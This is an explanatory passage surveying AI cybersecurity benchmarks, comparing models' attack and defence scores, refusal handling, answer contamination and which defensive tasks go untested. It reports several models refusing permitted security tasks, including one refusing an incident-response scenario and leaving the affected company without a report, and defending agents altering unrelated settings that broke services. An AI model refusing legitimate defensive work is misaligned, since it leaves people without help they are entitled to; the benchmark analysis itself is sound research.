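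### Weighing a missed attack against a false alarm

The F1 score doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 alerts are real. One model catches 95 of them and raises 495 false alarms, while another catches 80 and raises 20. The second has a better F1 score, 0.80 against 0.28, but it misses 15 more attacks. Choosing the first means checking about 32 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. A bank might gladly do that, but a small company with one analyst might not have the time.

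*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measures how many attacks a system finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, a limit based on what analysts can handle. In the study's simulated company, simple detection rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%.

Gemini models that filtered the alerts removed 90% of the false alarms they received, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Canale counts an attack as lost only if no alert about it remains. An attack often sets off many alerts, and an analyst may need to see only one.

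ALERT-BENCH counts each alert separately, which can make a system look worse than it is. The search for hidden web pages, one phase of its attack, produced 126 alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of them, so an analyst would have known about the search. Counting this way also gives little weight to phases that produce few alerts. The attempt to gain administrator rights produced only two, and AIDA missed one. That mistake barely changes the score, although it could matter more than dozens of missed scanning alerts.

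One way to limit the damage is to restrict which alerts the model may close. In Canale's best system, the most suspicious alerts go straight to an analyst, and Gemini 4 can close others only when it is very confident. The system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it was left to judge. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of the attacks, and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that hadn't been used to tune it, so the fixed rules can't be relied on to catch new types of attack.

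### When analysts disagree about the label

All these scores are calculated as if every alert had a correct label. But an alert can be wrong in different ways. A rule may report something that never happened, or it may correctly report an unusual login by an employee who turns out to be travelling. Analysts often call the second case a benign trigger. Closing it is right in hindsight, but an analyst who escalated it before learning about the trip may also have acted sensibly.

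Failed attacks are harder to classify. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, a study by Yang, Chen and colleagues of alerts in a working SOC, treats attempts as a separate category from true attacks. Automated scans constantly probe public websites, and many analysts would close an alert about a scan that the server rejected. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules create significantly more work for analysts when they don't separate successful actions from unsuccessful ones.

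This affects ALERT-BENCH because almost all its attack alerts report web requests that ended in errors. Its labels record whether an alert came from the attack, not whether it deserved an analyst's time. Some of the 40% that Direct-Prompt "missed" might be alerts that a busy SOC would want closed. But the scanning in this recording was the start of a larger attack, and an analyst who closed every alert about it would have lost an early warning.

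It can be hard to tell even whether an alert came from an attack. AuditBench took some of its logs from a public military dataset, in which the documented times of malicious activity often differed by seconds from the times in the logs. Anand and colleagues had three researchers search the logs for the matching events before they could use the dataset. SIABench uses recorded attack times to separate harmless from malicious traffic in its smaller set, so a similar error there could mislabel an alert.

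In ALERT-BENCH, three of the attack alerts came from log lines that differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number. AIDA missed all three. An agent might still have been able to use the surrounding activity to tell the attack lines from the harmless ones.

Experts can check labels individually. *SIR-Bench* (2026) recreates real incidents in a cloud environment, and security engineers review each variation. They reject about 15% because the sequence of events is unrealistic or too little evidence remains. The remaining cases are more likely to have a defensible answer, but the review may also remove some of the unclear cases that take up analysts' time.

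Other cases depend on facts outside the logs, such as an employee's role or a planned maintenance job. Earlier research cited in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* found that knowledge of the specific network improved people's decisions about alerts more than general security expertise did. ALERT-BENCH's agents can look up which machines exist but not who was scheduled to work on them. Its researchers suggest adding tools that provide this information. Without it, a sensible analyst would ask a colleague about some alerts, but the benchmark accepts only "dismiss" or "escalate".

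## The same models tested on attack and on defence

Leading AI models are good at exploiting software but can't yet defend against attacks without a lot of help, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), a news report on Simbian's threat-hunting benchmark. That benchmark tests only defence. Evidence about exploitation has to come from other benchmarks, which use different harnesses and budgets, and a model that scores 90% on one test and 4% on another may have had an easy test and a hard one. Several studies in 2025 and 2026 made a fairer comparison by testing the same models on both attack and defence under the same conditions.

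### Hacking puzzles and a ransomware investigation

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested 16 models on an attack benchmark and an investigation benchmark, using the same harness and changing only the tools.

For attack, they used 39 of Cybench's hacking puzzles. Each model had three attempts at every puzzle, or 117 in total.

The defensive test was Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a competition for security analysts created by the SIEM software company Splunk. The first version, BOTS v1, has public logs from a fictional company, Wayne Enterprises, covering a defaced website and an infection with the Cerber ransomware. Its 31 scored questions are worth 10,300 points in total. After a wrong answer, the agent gets a hint, which reduces the points it can still win. Agents search the logs in Splunk and can make a few outside enquiries, such as looking up who registered a web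 address.

Many of the questions build on earlier ones. For 23 of the 31 questions, the researchers gave the agent the correct earlier answers it needed, so one early mistake couldn't ruin the rest of the investigation.

Most attempts had a spending limit of $2.10, and any attempt that went over it failed. The table shows the main results under that limit.

| Model | Cybench attempts solved | Cybench attempts refused (of 117) | BOTS points won |
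|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 | 88.4% |

GPT-5.5 did best at attack and Claude Opus 4.8 did best at defence. Both leads are probably real. GPT-5.5 scored about 20 percentage points higher than Opus on Cybench, an attack benchmark (95% interval 9 to 31), and Opus scored about 13 points higher than GPT-5.5 on BOTS, a defence benchmark (95% interval 1 to 27).

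Costs followed the same pattern. On Cybench, a successful attempt cost about 39 cents with GPT-5.5 and $1.06 with Opus. On BOTS, a correct answer cost about 67 cents with GPT-5.5 and 32 cents with Opus. (The paper's Cybench figures are three times as high, apparently because it divides the cost of all three attempts at the puzzles by the average number solved per attempt.) These costs include tokens and paid lookups but not servers, the Splunk software or analysts' time checking the answers.

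Comparing one model's defence and attack scores is harder. Opus won 93.9% of the points on BOTS and succeeded in 76.2% of its Cybench attempts, but this doesn't show that it is better at defence than attack, because the BOTS questions might be easier, especially with hints and earlier answers supplied.

### What a higher spending limit bought

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra money helps attack more than it helps investigation. To test this, they rescored the finished attempts, counting any that cost more than 80 cents as failures. The table compares the new scores with the originals. The Opus figures for Cybench come from an earlier run than the one above.

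| Model | Cybench, 80-cent limit | Cybench, original limit | BOTS, 80-cent limit | BOTS, original limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Their explanation is that an agent working on a puzzle can spend extra money recovering from false starts and trying other ideas. DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new puzzles after more than 800 tool calls. In an investigation, an agent that has overlooked the important field in the logs tends to spend the extra money on more searches that don't help. On BOTS, DeepSeek made about 48 tool calls per question, while Opus made six or seven and scored far higher.

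This is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. Opus gained little on BOTS because it had already won 91% of the points under the lower limit. GPT-5.5 had more room to improve on BOTS than on Cybench, and it gained more on BOTS. Some of that gain may come from the price list, since buying one web address's registration history cost $1.29, more than the entire 80-cent limit.

DeepSeek had plenty of room for improvement on BOTS but gained nothing. The researchers also ran it with a limit of $4.20, and its score rose by only 0.9 points. But DeepSeek didn't use the extra money, as the whole run cost about $39, compared with $44 under the $2.10 limit. It also hit a separate limit on the number of messages in 14 of its 93 attempts. The test therefore can't show what more investigation would have achieved.

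### Answering without the logs

BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, so its answers may be in the models' training data. The harness filtered out web searches that might lead to published solutions, but it couldn't remove what a model had already learned. To check for contamination, Kassianik and colleagues gave six models the same questions without the logs or any other tools, once with the question alone and once with the earlier answers as well.

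| Model | Question only | With earlier answers | With earlier answers and the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9% | 62.1% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | 77.2% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.4% | 39.3% | 92.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6% | 19.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.1% | 18.9% | 83.7% |

Three of the models won about half the points without seeing any evidence. Sol and Terra scored within a point of each other when they had the logs, but without them Sol scored nearly three times as much as Terra. If the answers were merely easy to guess, the two should have done about equally well without the logs too, so the gap suggests that Sol remembered some of the answers. The researchers say the results are consistent with contamination but don't establish how it happened.

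Giving the models the answers to earlier questions raised every score, by 27 points for Sol and 25 for Opus. An earlier answer can narrow the possibilities, for example by identifying the attacker's address when the next question is what the attacker did from it. It may also help a model recognise the exercise and recall the rest of it.

Subtracting a model's score without the logs from its score with them wouldn't properly correct for remembered answers, because the model might have found those answers in the logs anyway. Comparing the two scores does show which results to trust more. Fable 5 rose from 20% to 88% when it had the logs, so most of its score must come from searching them. It also made the fewest tool calls, about three per question. Opus made few searches too, but that may be because it already knew many of the answers.

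The study reports no such check for Cybench, so memory could have raised the attack scores by an unknown amount.

### Seventy-seven out of seventy-eight

Refusals distort the attack scores even more. Fable 5 refused in every Cybench attempt before using any tools, so its score of zero reflects Anthropic's policy rather than the model's ability.

GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 77 of its 117 attempts (65.8%) and refused 39. Its success rate on the 78 attempts it didn't refuse was 98.7%, but that figure may not reflect its real ability.

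However, Kassianik and colleagues counted an attempt as a refusal only if it had failed. If Terra refused at some point but still submitted the flag, the attempt counted as a success. Leaving out refusals can therefore remove failed attempts but never successful ones.

The method of detecting refusals makes this worse. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it used no tool and contained an apology, a mention of policy or a statement of inability. It also counted replies that the provider's filter had blocked. A model that worked hard on a puzzle, gave up and wrote that it was unable to find the flag could therefore be counted as having refused.

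The same calculation, which excludes refusals, gives absurd results for other models. GPT-5.5 and Sol both score 100%, even though GPT-5.5 succeeded in 110 attempts and refused 7, while Sol succeeded in 11 and refused 106.

The 65.8% doesn't measure Terra's ability either, because it counts all 39 refused attempts as failures. If Terra had solved them all, it would have scored 116 out of 117. The table doesn't show where between these two scores Terra's ability lies.

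In July 2026, OpenAI verified the researchers' account, which can reduce restrictions on security work, and the researchers tested the GPT-5.6 models again. Terra solved 85.5% of the Cybench attempts and Sol 87.2%. But Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, and all three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS, where they hadn't refused anything. Something other than the refusals must have varied between the runs, perhaps the provider's settings or chance. The researchers don't attribute the changes to verification alone.

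CyberStrike, a benchmark from the AI company Turing, leaves refusals out of its scores. It has 120 defensive tasks, mostly repairing code, along with 68 offensive tasks and 12 forensic investigations. According to Turing's *Announcing CyberStrike* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 262 of its 600 attempts, nearly all on offensive tasks. Its offensive score of 6% covers only the tasks it did not refuse. Under this rule, a model that refused everything, as Fable 5 did on Cybench, would have no score instead of a zero.

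CyberStrike tested six models in the same harness, and some did better on defence while others did better on offence. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33% of both the defensive and the offensive tasks. Claude Opus 5 did better on defence (31% against 23%) and Grok 4.5 on offence (26% against 16%). The best score on the forensic tasks was 22%, but an agent could reconstruct an attack correctly and still fail because its report left out one event or ATT&CK label. Incomplete evidence or reports accounted for 97% of the forensic failures. There were only 12 forensic tasks, and the score may reflect the marking more than the models' ability to investigate.

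### A leaderboard with missing attackers

Cisco's Sec-ACE, released in December 2026, is much larger, with 1,294 tasks and results for 28 models. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) explains how the benchmark grades each kind of task. *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, gives the size of each of the benchmark's four task families and names the leading models.

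| Family | Tasks | What decides success | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF puzzles | 850 | Exact flag | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Exploiting live systems | 229 | Flag or completed objective | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigating intrusions | 37 scenarios with 325 questions | Answer key | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairing real flaws | 178 | Judge model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

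Different models lead in attack, investigation and repair. Scores also vary within a family. On questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry, no model got more than 64.3% right, while the best model scored 4% in Simbian's test, which gave agents no questions to guide them.

A judge model decides whether each patch fixes the flaw by comparing the patch with the flaw's published description. The judge may spot a superficial patch but can also approve one that breaks the program. Cisco separately reports whether a known exploit still works and whether the patch passes the project's hidden tests, where those checks are available. Repair also uses a different harness from the other three families, which could account for part of any difference between repair and attack scores.

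The bigger problem for comparing attack with defence is that ten of the 28 models have no offensive results. Yang and Karbasi explain that, for eight of the ten, the provider refused offensive tasks or doesn't offer the model for such tasks. The ten models have seven of the eight best defence scores.

GPT-6 Cyber is therefore the best attacker among 18 models, but those 18 don't include most of the strongest defenders. Providers may well put the tightest restrictions on their most capable models, so the absence of these defenders doesn't show that good defenders make poor attackers.

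### Defending while under attack

In attack-and-defence contests, which CAIBench also uses, each team protects a vulnerable machine while attacking its opponent's identical one. The contests penalise a team that stops an attack by shutting down the service.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The table shows how often the 46 teams succeeded under increasingly strict definitions of defence.

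| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looked much stronger than attack until services had to stay available. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins, and lost points when something stopped working.

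The starting conditions favoured the defenders, who had full administrator access to their own machine, while the attackers had only the other machine's address. The two roles also affected each other, since a quick repair lowers the opponent's chance of breaking in. A team could meet the strictest definition partly by luck if its opponent never found a way in.

Only the first gap, between 28% and 54%, was statistically significant. For the comparison between breaking in and keeping services available, the 95% interval runs from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. A test this small could easily miss a real advantage for either side, so Balassone and colleagues go too far when they write, in a 2026 conference version of the paper, that their results "directly contradict" claims that AI favours attackers. They couldn't add more matches because the contest platform closed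 in June 2025.

Results in these contests also depend on the harness. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching a model with a suitable harness could change its results by a factor of up to 2.6.

In November, 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) described a 466-match tournament from a paper published the month before. The paper introduces CyberArena, a contest system from researchers at 2077AI, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions. Twelve combinations of model and harness played matches of three 20-minute rounds. Each round had new flags to steal, and patches from earlier rounds stayed in place. Capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own and keeping the service working each counted for a third of the score. Each task had its own test of normal use, so a defender couldn't just block all traffic.

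GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and the open model GLM-5.3 with 68.5. These scores are relative, like chess ratings, so they can't show whether attack is easier than defence. Combinations that were better at attack also tended to be better at defence, with a correlation of 0.85 across all 12.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the 40 tasks in ordinary testing, with two tries and nobody defending. In the third round of the contest, their capture rates on the same 30 tasks were 52%, 37% and 35%. Some of that drop must be due to the opponents' patches, but the agents also had to divide their time between attack and defence.

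Speed mattered a good deal. Sol typically deployed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, while the other models took 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, Opus 4.8 found the same flaw as Sol and two variants that Sol had missed. But it held all three fixes for a single update almost 19 minutes into the round, long after Sol had taken the flag. Opus might have scored higher on a benchmark that graded only the finished patch.

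Active defenders also make attacks on simulated networks much less successful. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on undefended networks and 0% to 55% against AI defenders. On one military network, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a company network, it cut the number of machines the attacker took over by 45%. Models that solved AISI's undefended ranges might do considerably worse on them against a defender like this.

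### The same flaw, attacked and repaired

BountyBench tests agents separately on detecting, exploiting and patching the same flaws in real code. It values the work by bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay people who report flaws. Kassianik and colleagues note that this expresses success in dollars. One serious flaw can then count for more than several trivial ones, whereas a simple success rate counts every flaw equally. But a bounty also depends on what the company can afford, and it doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to exploit or repair.

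*SEC-bench* (2025) uses the same crash detector to grade both exploits and patches. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar grading rule to 209 publicly known memory flaws. Agents received the same information about the crash whether they were attacking or repairing.

| Model and harness | Flaws triggered (of 209) | Flaws repaired (of 209) |
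|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 |

This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 triggered such flaws more reliably than they repaired them. The repair test was fairly lenient, since a patch only had to build and stop the crash. Opus 4.7 had the most trouble with use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. It triggered all 20 but repaired only 11.

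GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 14 more flaws than it triggered, although that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 triggered 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. Attack may have improved faster than repair between these two models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

The researchers also tested seven systems in five private software environments, including real flaws that nobody had yet patched or publicly described. Scores ran from 0 to 1 with partial credit, and a repair had to keep the software working. Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. In two of those three, every system scored 0 for repair.

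Whether attack or repair scored higher also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. On a separate set of cryptography tasks, repair scored higher than attack in both environments. Attack and repair had different marking schemes, so a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 may reflect the marking more than the models' abilities.

Heldt and colleagues then let the attacker read the defender's patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but that count includes rounds in which the patch didn't build or broke the program. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail, so it isn't clear how many patches the attacker got around. In a separate check of 524 cases where the original exploit had stopped working, at least one other exploit still succeeded in 92, although some of those cases were unfinished repairs.

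These studies don't show that models in general attack better than they defend. Opus 4.8 led an investigation benchmark and GPT-5.5 led an attack benchmark in the same harness. On identical flaws, whether attack or defence went better depended on the model and the software. Several systems did exploit flaws more reliably than they repaired them, which matters to anyone planning to rely on them for patches. This doesn't prove they are less skilled at repair, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close every one and keep the service running. An agent equally skilled at both would still tend to score lower on defence.

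## Which defensive tasks public benchmarks leave out

"Defence" can mean repairing code or investigating an intrusion, and benchmark names rarely make clear which. In September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a Cyber Index, which it describes as a measure of cyber defence ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) also presents the index as a test of defence.

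The Artificial Analysis index combines three tests in which a model works from source code. In CWE-Bench-AA, the model audits a real repository for a flaw in a given area and patches it. In DeepsecBench-AA, it looks for flaws that experts have already confirmed. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, which uses 131 of the CyberGym-E2E tasks, it finds, triggers and repairs memory errors. None of the tests requires the model to read an alert or deal with an intruder. Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limit and plans to add incident response.

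Seven weeks later, the security company GreyNoise released its own AI Cyber Index, with 145 problems. Models write rules that detect malicious network traffic and files, and reconstruct attacks from recorded evidence. The two indexes share no type of task, despite their nearly identical names. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also tested rule writing, using logs from Linux machines and Microsoft's cloud.

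Other benchmarks divide the work differently. Sec-ACE uses "defense" for investigations and puts repair in a separate category, while most of CyberStrike's defensive tasks are repairs. A company that chose a model for its SOC because it was "best at defense" could therefore get one that had never been tested on logs.

### The benchmarks by function

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which NIST published in 2024, offers a more precise vocabulary. It groups an organisation's security work into six functions. For a shop with the login page from earlier, they might include:

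- *Govern*: deciding who is responsible for customers' passwords and how much risk is acceptable
- *Identify*: listing the shop's systems and finding their weaknesses
- *Protect*: repairing the login page and limiting what each account can do
- *Detect*: noticing the sign-in from Singapore and working out whether it is suspicious
- *Respond*: tracing what the intruder did and locking them out
- *Recover*: restoring damaged records and getting the shop running again

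The table places the main benchmarks under these functions. A model "answers" if it works from material somebody has selected for it, "investigates" if it has to search for evidence, and "acts" if it writes or changes code, a detection rule or a running system. Some placements are debatable because the framework describes what an organisation should achieve and wasn't designed for sorting AI tests.

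| Function | Benchmark | What the model does | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | CyberMetric | Answers questions drawn partly from security standards | Answers |
| Identify | CTIBench | Names a flaw's type and estimates its severity | Answers |
| Identify, protect | Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Finds and repairs flaws in source code | Investigates, acts |
| Protect | CWEval, BaxBench, SecRepoBench | Writes code that has to withstand attacks | Acts |
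| Protect | AutoPatchBench, PatchEval | Repairs known flaws | Acts |
| Detect | ALERT-BENCH | Dismisses or escalates alerts | Investigates |
| Detect | Cyber Defense Benchmark | Searches Windows logs for malicious events | Investigates |
| Detect | CTI-REALM | Writes detection rules | Investigates, acts |
| Detect, respond | GreyNoise AI Cyber Index | Writes detection rules and reconstructs attacks | Investigates, acts |
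| Respond | CyberSOCEval | Answers questions about malware and threat reports | Answers |
| Respond | ExCyTIn-Bench, SIABench | Answers questions by searching logs or files | Investigates |
| Respond | LEGION | Traces an attack from one alert | Investigates |
| Respond | *SecRespond* | Examines a hacked server's disk and plans the clean-up | Investigates |
| Protect, respond | CyberArena, CAIBench's contests | Defends a live machine against another agent | Acts |
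| Recover | None | | |

In public benchmarks, models mostly act on code. In tasks set after a break-in, they usually investigate and then write an answer. Only the contests let models change a running system during an attack. The Govern row also has few entries, but that matters less because deciding how much risk to accept is a job for a company's managers.

A test limited to code also misses many of the ways intruders get in. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 31% of breaches in its data began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. The other 69% began in ways that include stolen passwords and phishing. CrowdStrike sells defensive products, so it has an interest in drawing attention to that 69%, but the point holds because even a perfect patch for a login page won't stop someone who has the administrator's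 password.

### Writing rules to catch an attack

CrowdStrike's essay goes too far in claiming that public benchmarks don't test whether AI can detect attackers' behaviour in real telemetry or write detection logic for particular techniques. The CTI-REALM benchmark had come out five months earlier. Microsoft researchers used 37 public threat reports and detection references to stage attacks on Linux machines, in the Azure cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. They recorded the resulting logs together with harmless background activity.

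An agent has to find the relevant report, explore the logs and write a rule in two formats. One is Sigma, which the answer key in Simbian's threat-hunting test is also based on, and the other is a query that runs directly on the logs. The quality of the finished rule counts for 65% of the score. The other 35% is for intermediate steps, such as finding the right report and looking in the right tables.

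Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score of 16 model configurations on 50 tasks, at 0.637. It earned about 76% of the points for the intermediate steps but only 57% of those for the rule itself, so the overall score somewhat overstates the quality of its rules. Its lead is also uncertain, because GPT-5's score of 0.572 falls within Opus 4.6's 95% interval of 0.56 to 0.71.

Each log source covers only one to three days, and the agent can test its queries on logs that contain the attack. A detection rule in a working SOC has to run for months on activity its author has never seen. A rule that fits the recorded attack might raise hundreds of false alarms when the company installs new software, or miss a slightly changed version of the attack.

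*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a way to compare AI-written rules with human ones. The researchers remove one expert-written rule from an agent's knowledge base and give the agent a malicious email that the rule had caught. They then test the agent's new rule on labelled emails and compare it with the expert's. The study covers only one company's email product, but the method could work for other kinds of rule. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) cites another benchmark, GenTI, which tests intrusion-detection rules for unseen attacks. Rule writing is therefore no longer missing from benchmarks, but how long the rules stay effective is still largely untested.

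### A clean-up plan that nobody carries out

*SecRespond* comes closest to testing the whole response to an intrusion. Its researchers attacked ten cloud servers over a network, using real flaws or weak settings, and saved a copy of each disk. An agent receives the disk copy, the alerts and the security scan results. It must report what the intruder did and which weaknesses remain, then write a plan for repairing the server.

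Only 30% to 40% of the attack actions could set off an alert. An agent would find traces of the others only by searching the disk, for example for a changed setting that lets the intruder back in after a restart. Three judge models marked each answer against a total of 280 checkpoints. The detection score covers finding a problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause, and the planning score covers whether the proposed repair is correct and complete.

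| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. Their plans usually began sensibly, for example by stopping a malicious program, but often left out later steps, such as replacing stolen passwords or checking that the business service still worked after the clean-up.

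Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first only because the researchers excluded refusals from its score. It refused every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, which involved a self-spreading malicious package, so its score covers only the other nine. A company with that infection would have received no report from the model. Counting the refusal as zero would lower the model's average across detection and planning from 72.4% to about 65%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 and several others.

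The bigger limitation is that nobody carries out the plans. The judges only read them, so they could miss a reasonable-looking command that would delete the customer database.

### Containing the intruder and restoring the system

Suppose the account that signed in from Singapore also runs the shop's payment system. Locking the account would stop both the intruder and the payments. A good test of containment would need to measure both effects on a running system.

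In attack-and-defence contests, a team loses points if its repairs stop a service, but each team has only one machine to look after. A company might have to choose between disconnecting a whole office and letting an intruder stay a little longer while analysts find out what else the intruder controls.

Two research systems deal with larger networks. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) presents agents that propose recovery actions and turn them into commands, with a working copy of the network to check their reasoning. The researchers tested the system on a network with 33 components under three attacks. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports that its agent's recovery time was 23% shorter than that of the models it was compared with. Its researchers want future tests to use more realistic estimates of how long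 each action takes, which could change that figure considerably.

In both studies, researchers tested their own system, and neither study offers a shared benchmark on which other models have scores. There doesn't yet seem to be a public benchmark for the rest of recovery either, such as rebuilding servers from backups, checking that the backups are clean and deciding which service to restore first. A high score on *SecRespond* is some evidence that a model could help write a recovery plan, but weak evidence that it could safely carry one out.

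### Cloud accounts and industrial equipment

Several investigation benchmarks already involve the cloud. ExCyTIn-Bench uses Azure sign-in records, eight of CTI-REALM's 50 tasks involve attacks on Azure, and *SecRespond* includes checks for unsafe cloud settings. Antipov reports that Sec-ACE's investigations include Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage staff accounts.

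Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* covers more cloud providers, but it tests attacks. Its agents exploit chains of misconfigurations in Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds and in Kubernetes. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can tighten a company's access settings while still letting employees do their jobs, which is a large part of what cloud security teams do. If a benchmark didn't check that employees could still work, a model that removed everyone's access would appear very secure.

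Benchmarks for industrial equipment also test attack more than defence. *CritBench* (2026) sets security tasks in digital electricity substations and focuses on whether agents can navigate and exploit industrial systems. *PLCBench* (2026) uses real industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, to test whether an agent with access to one can cause lasting physical effects.

There doesn't appear to be a comparable public test for people defending industrial equipment. Good scores on office networks might not carry over, because *CritBench* points out that physical safety and continuous operation matter more than keeping data secret in industrial systems. Disconnecting a suspicious laptop usually causes little disruption, but disconnecting a substation controller could cut off the power.

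### Long periods and attackers who react

Most of the recordings are short. ALERT-BENCH replays four days of activity, and LEGION's attacks last up to several days. ExCyTIn combines its logs into a 44-day set, but the agent searches it after the recorded activity has ended, with a question to guide it.

ALERT-BENCH's agents saw one alert at a time, which is a different job from watching a network for 44 days. An analyst who learned last week that an employee was working from Singapore can use that when the next alert arrives. The test couldn't show whether the agents would learn from earlier cases or gradually become too willing to dismiss familiar alerts.

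A recorded intruder also can't respond to the defender. A real one might notice that an account had been locked and switch to another, or start deleting files before losing access. CyberArena and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* do test this part of defence with live opponents, but the test is less demanding when the attackers are weak. In the Hack The Box matches, few defenders had to deal with a capable intruder who was already inside, because only one team out of 46 gained full control of the opposing machine, according to Alias Robotics.

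### Two trials on real systems

None of the benchmarks in the table scores an analyst and a model working together, although companies are likely to use models that way. Two British government trials give some evidence about this kind of joint work.

The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month of weekly hackathons at nine government organisations. Teams built their own tools around AI models to search the government's public code for flaws. One team had a series of agents challenge each other's conclusions before a person checked the results. Another ran conventional scanners first and gave their warnings to a model as leads.

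The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, about £32 per finding. Some were serious, including a flaw in a key digital service's code repository that would have let an outsider run programs on the machine handling its automated tasks. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The £32 excludes the cost of staff, who had to check the findings and arrange repairs. Models flagged possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them. The case study also doesn't report how many of the 407 were new, how many were serious, or how many false alarms the teams discarded.

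The Coordination Centre concludes that how a team uses a model matters more than which model it chooses. This fits the earlier evidence about harnesses, but the trial wasn't designed to test it. Teams chose their own methods and worked on different code, so a team's success could reflect its tools, its staff or the number of flaws in its code.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller exercise that compared methods on one system. Over two weeks, staff used several models to look for unsafe settings in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access, and tried three approaches:

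- A coding agent reviewed the source code.
- An autonomous agent explored the running system and tried to reach data it shouldn't see.
- A security researcher directed a model and approved each action.

The code review was the easiest to set up and produced the most warnings rated high or critical. But many of the reported problems were harmless, less serious than the model had rated them, or already dealt with elsewhere in the code. Experienced engineers had to sort through the warnings, so this method took the most human effort.

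Both of the other approaches found a way for an ordinary user to access other people's data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

The exercise also tested AISI's alarms, which were the same as those on its real platform. A basic commercial system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions. These results measure the alarms, not how well a model would have handled the alerts.

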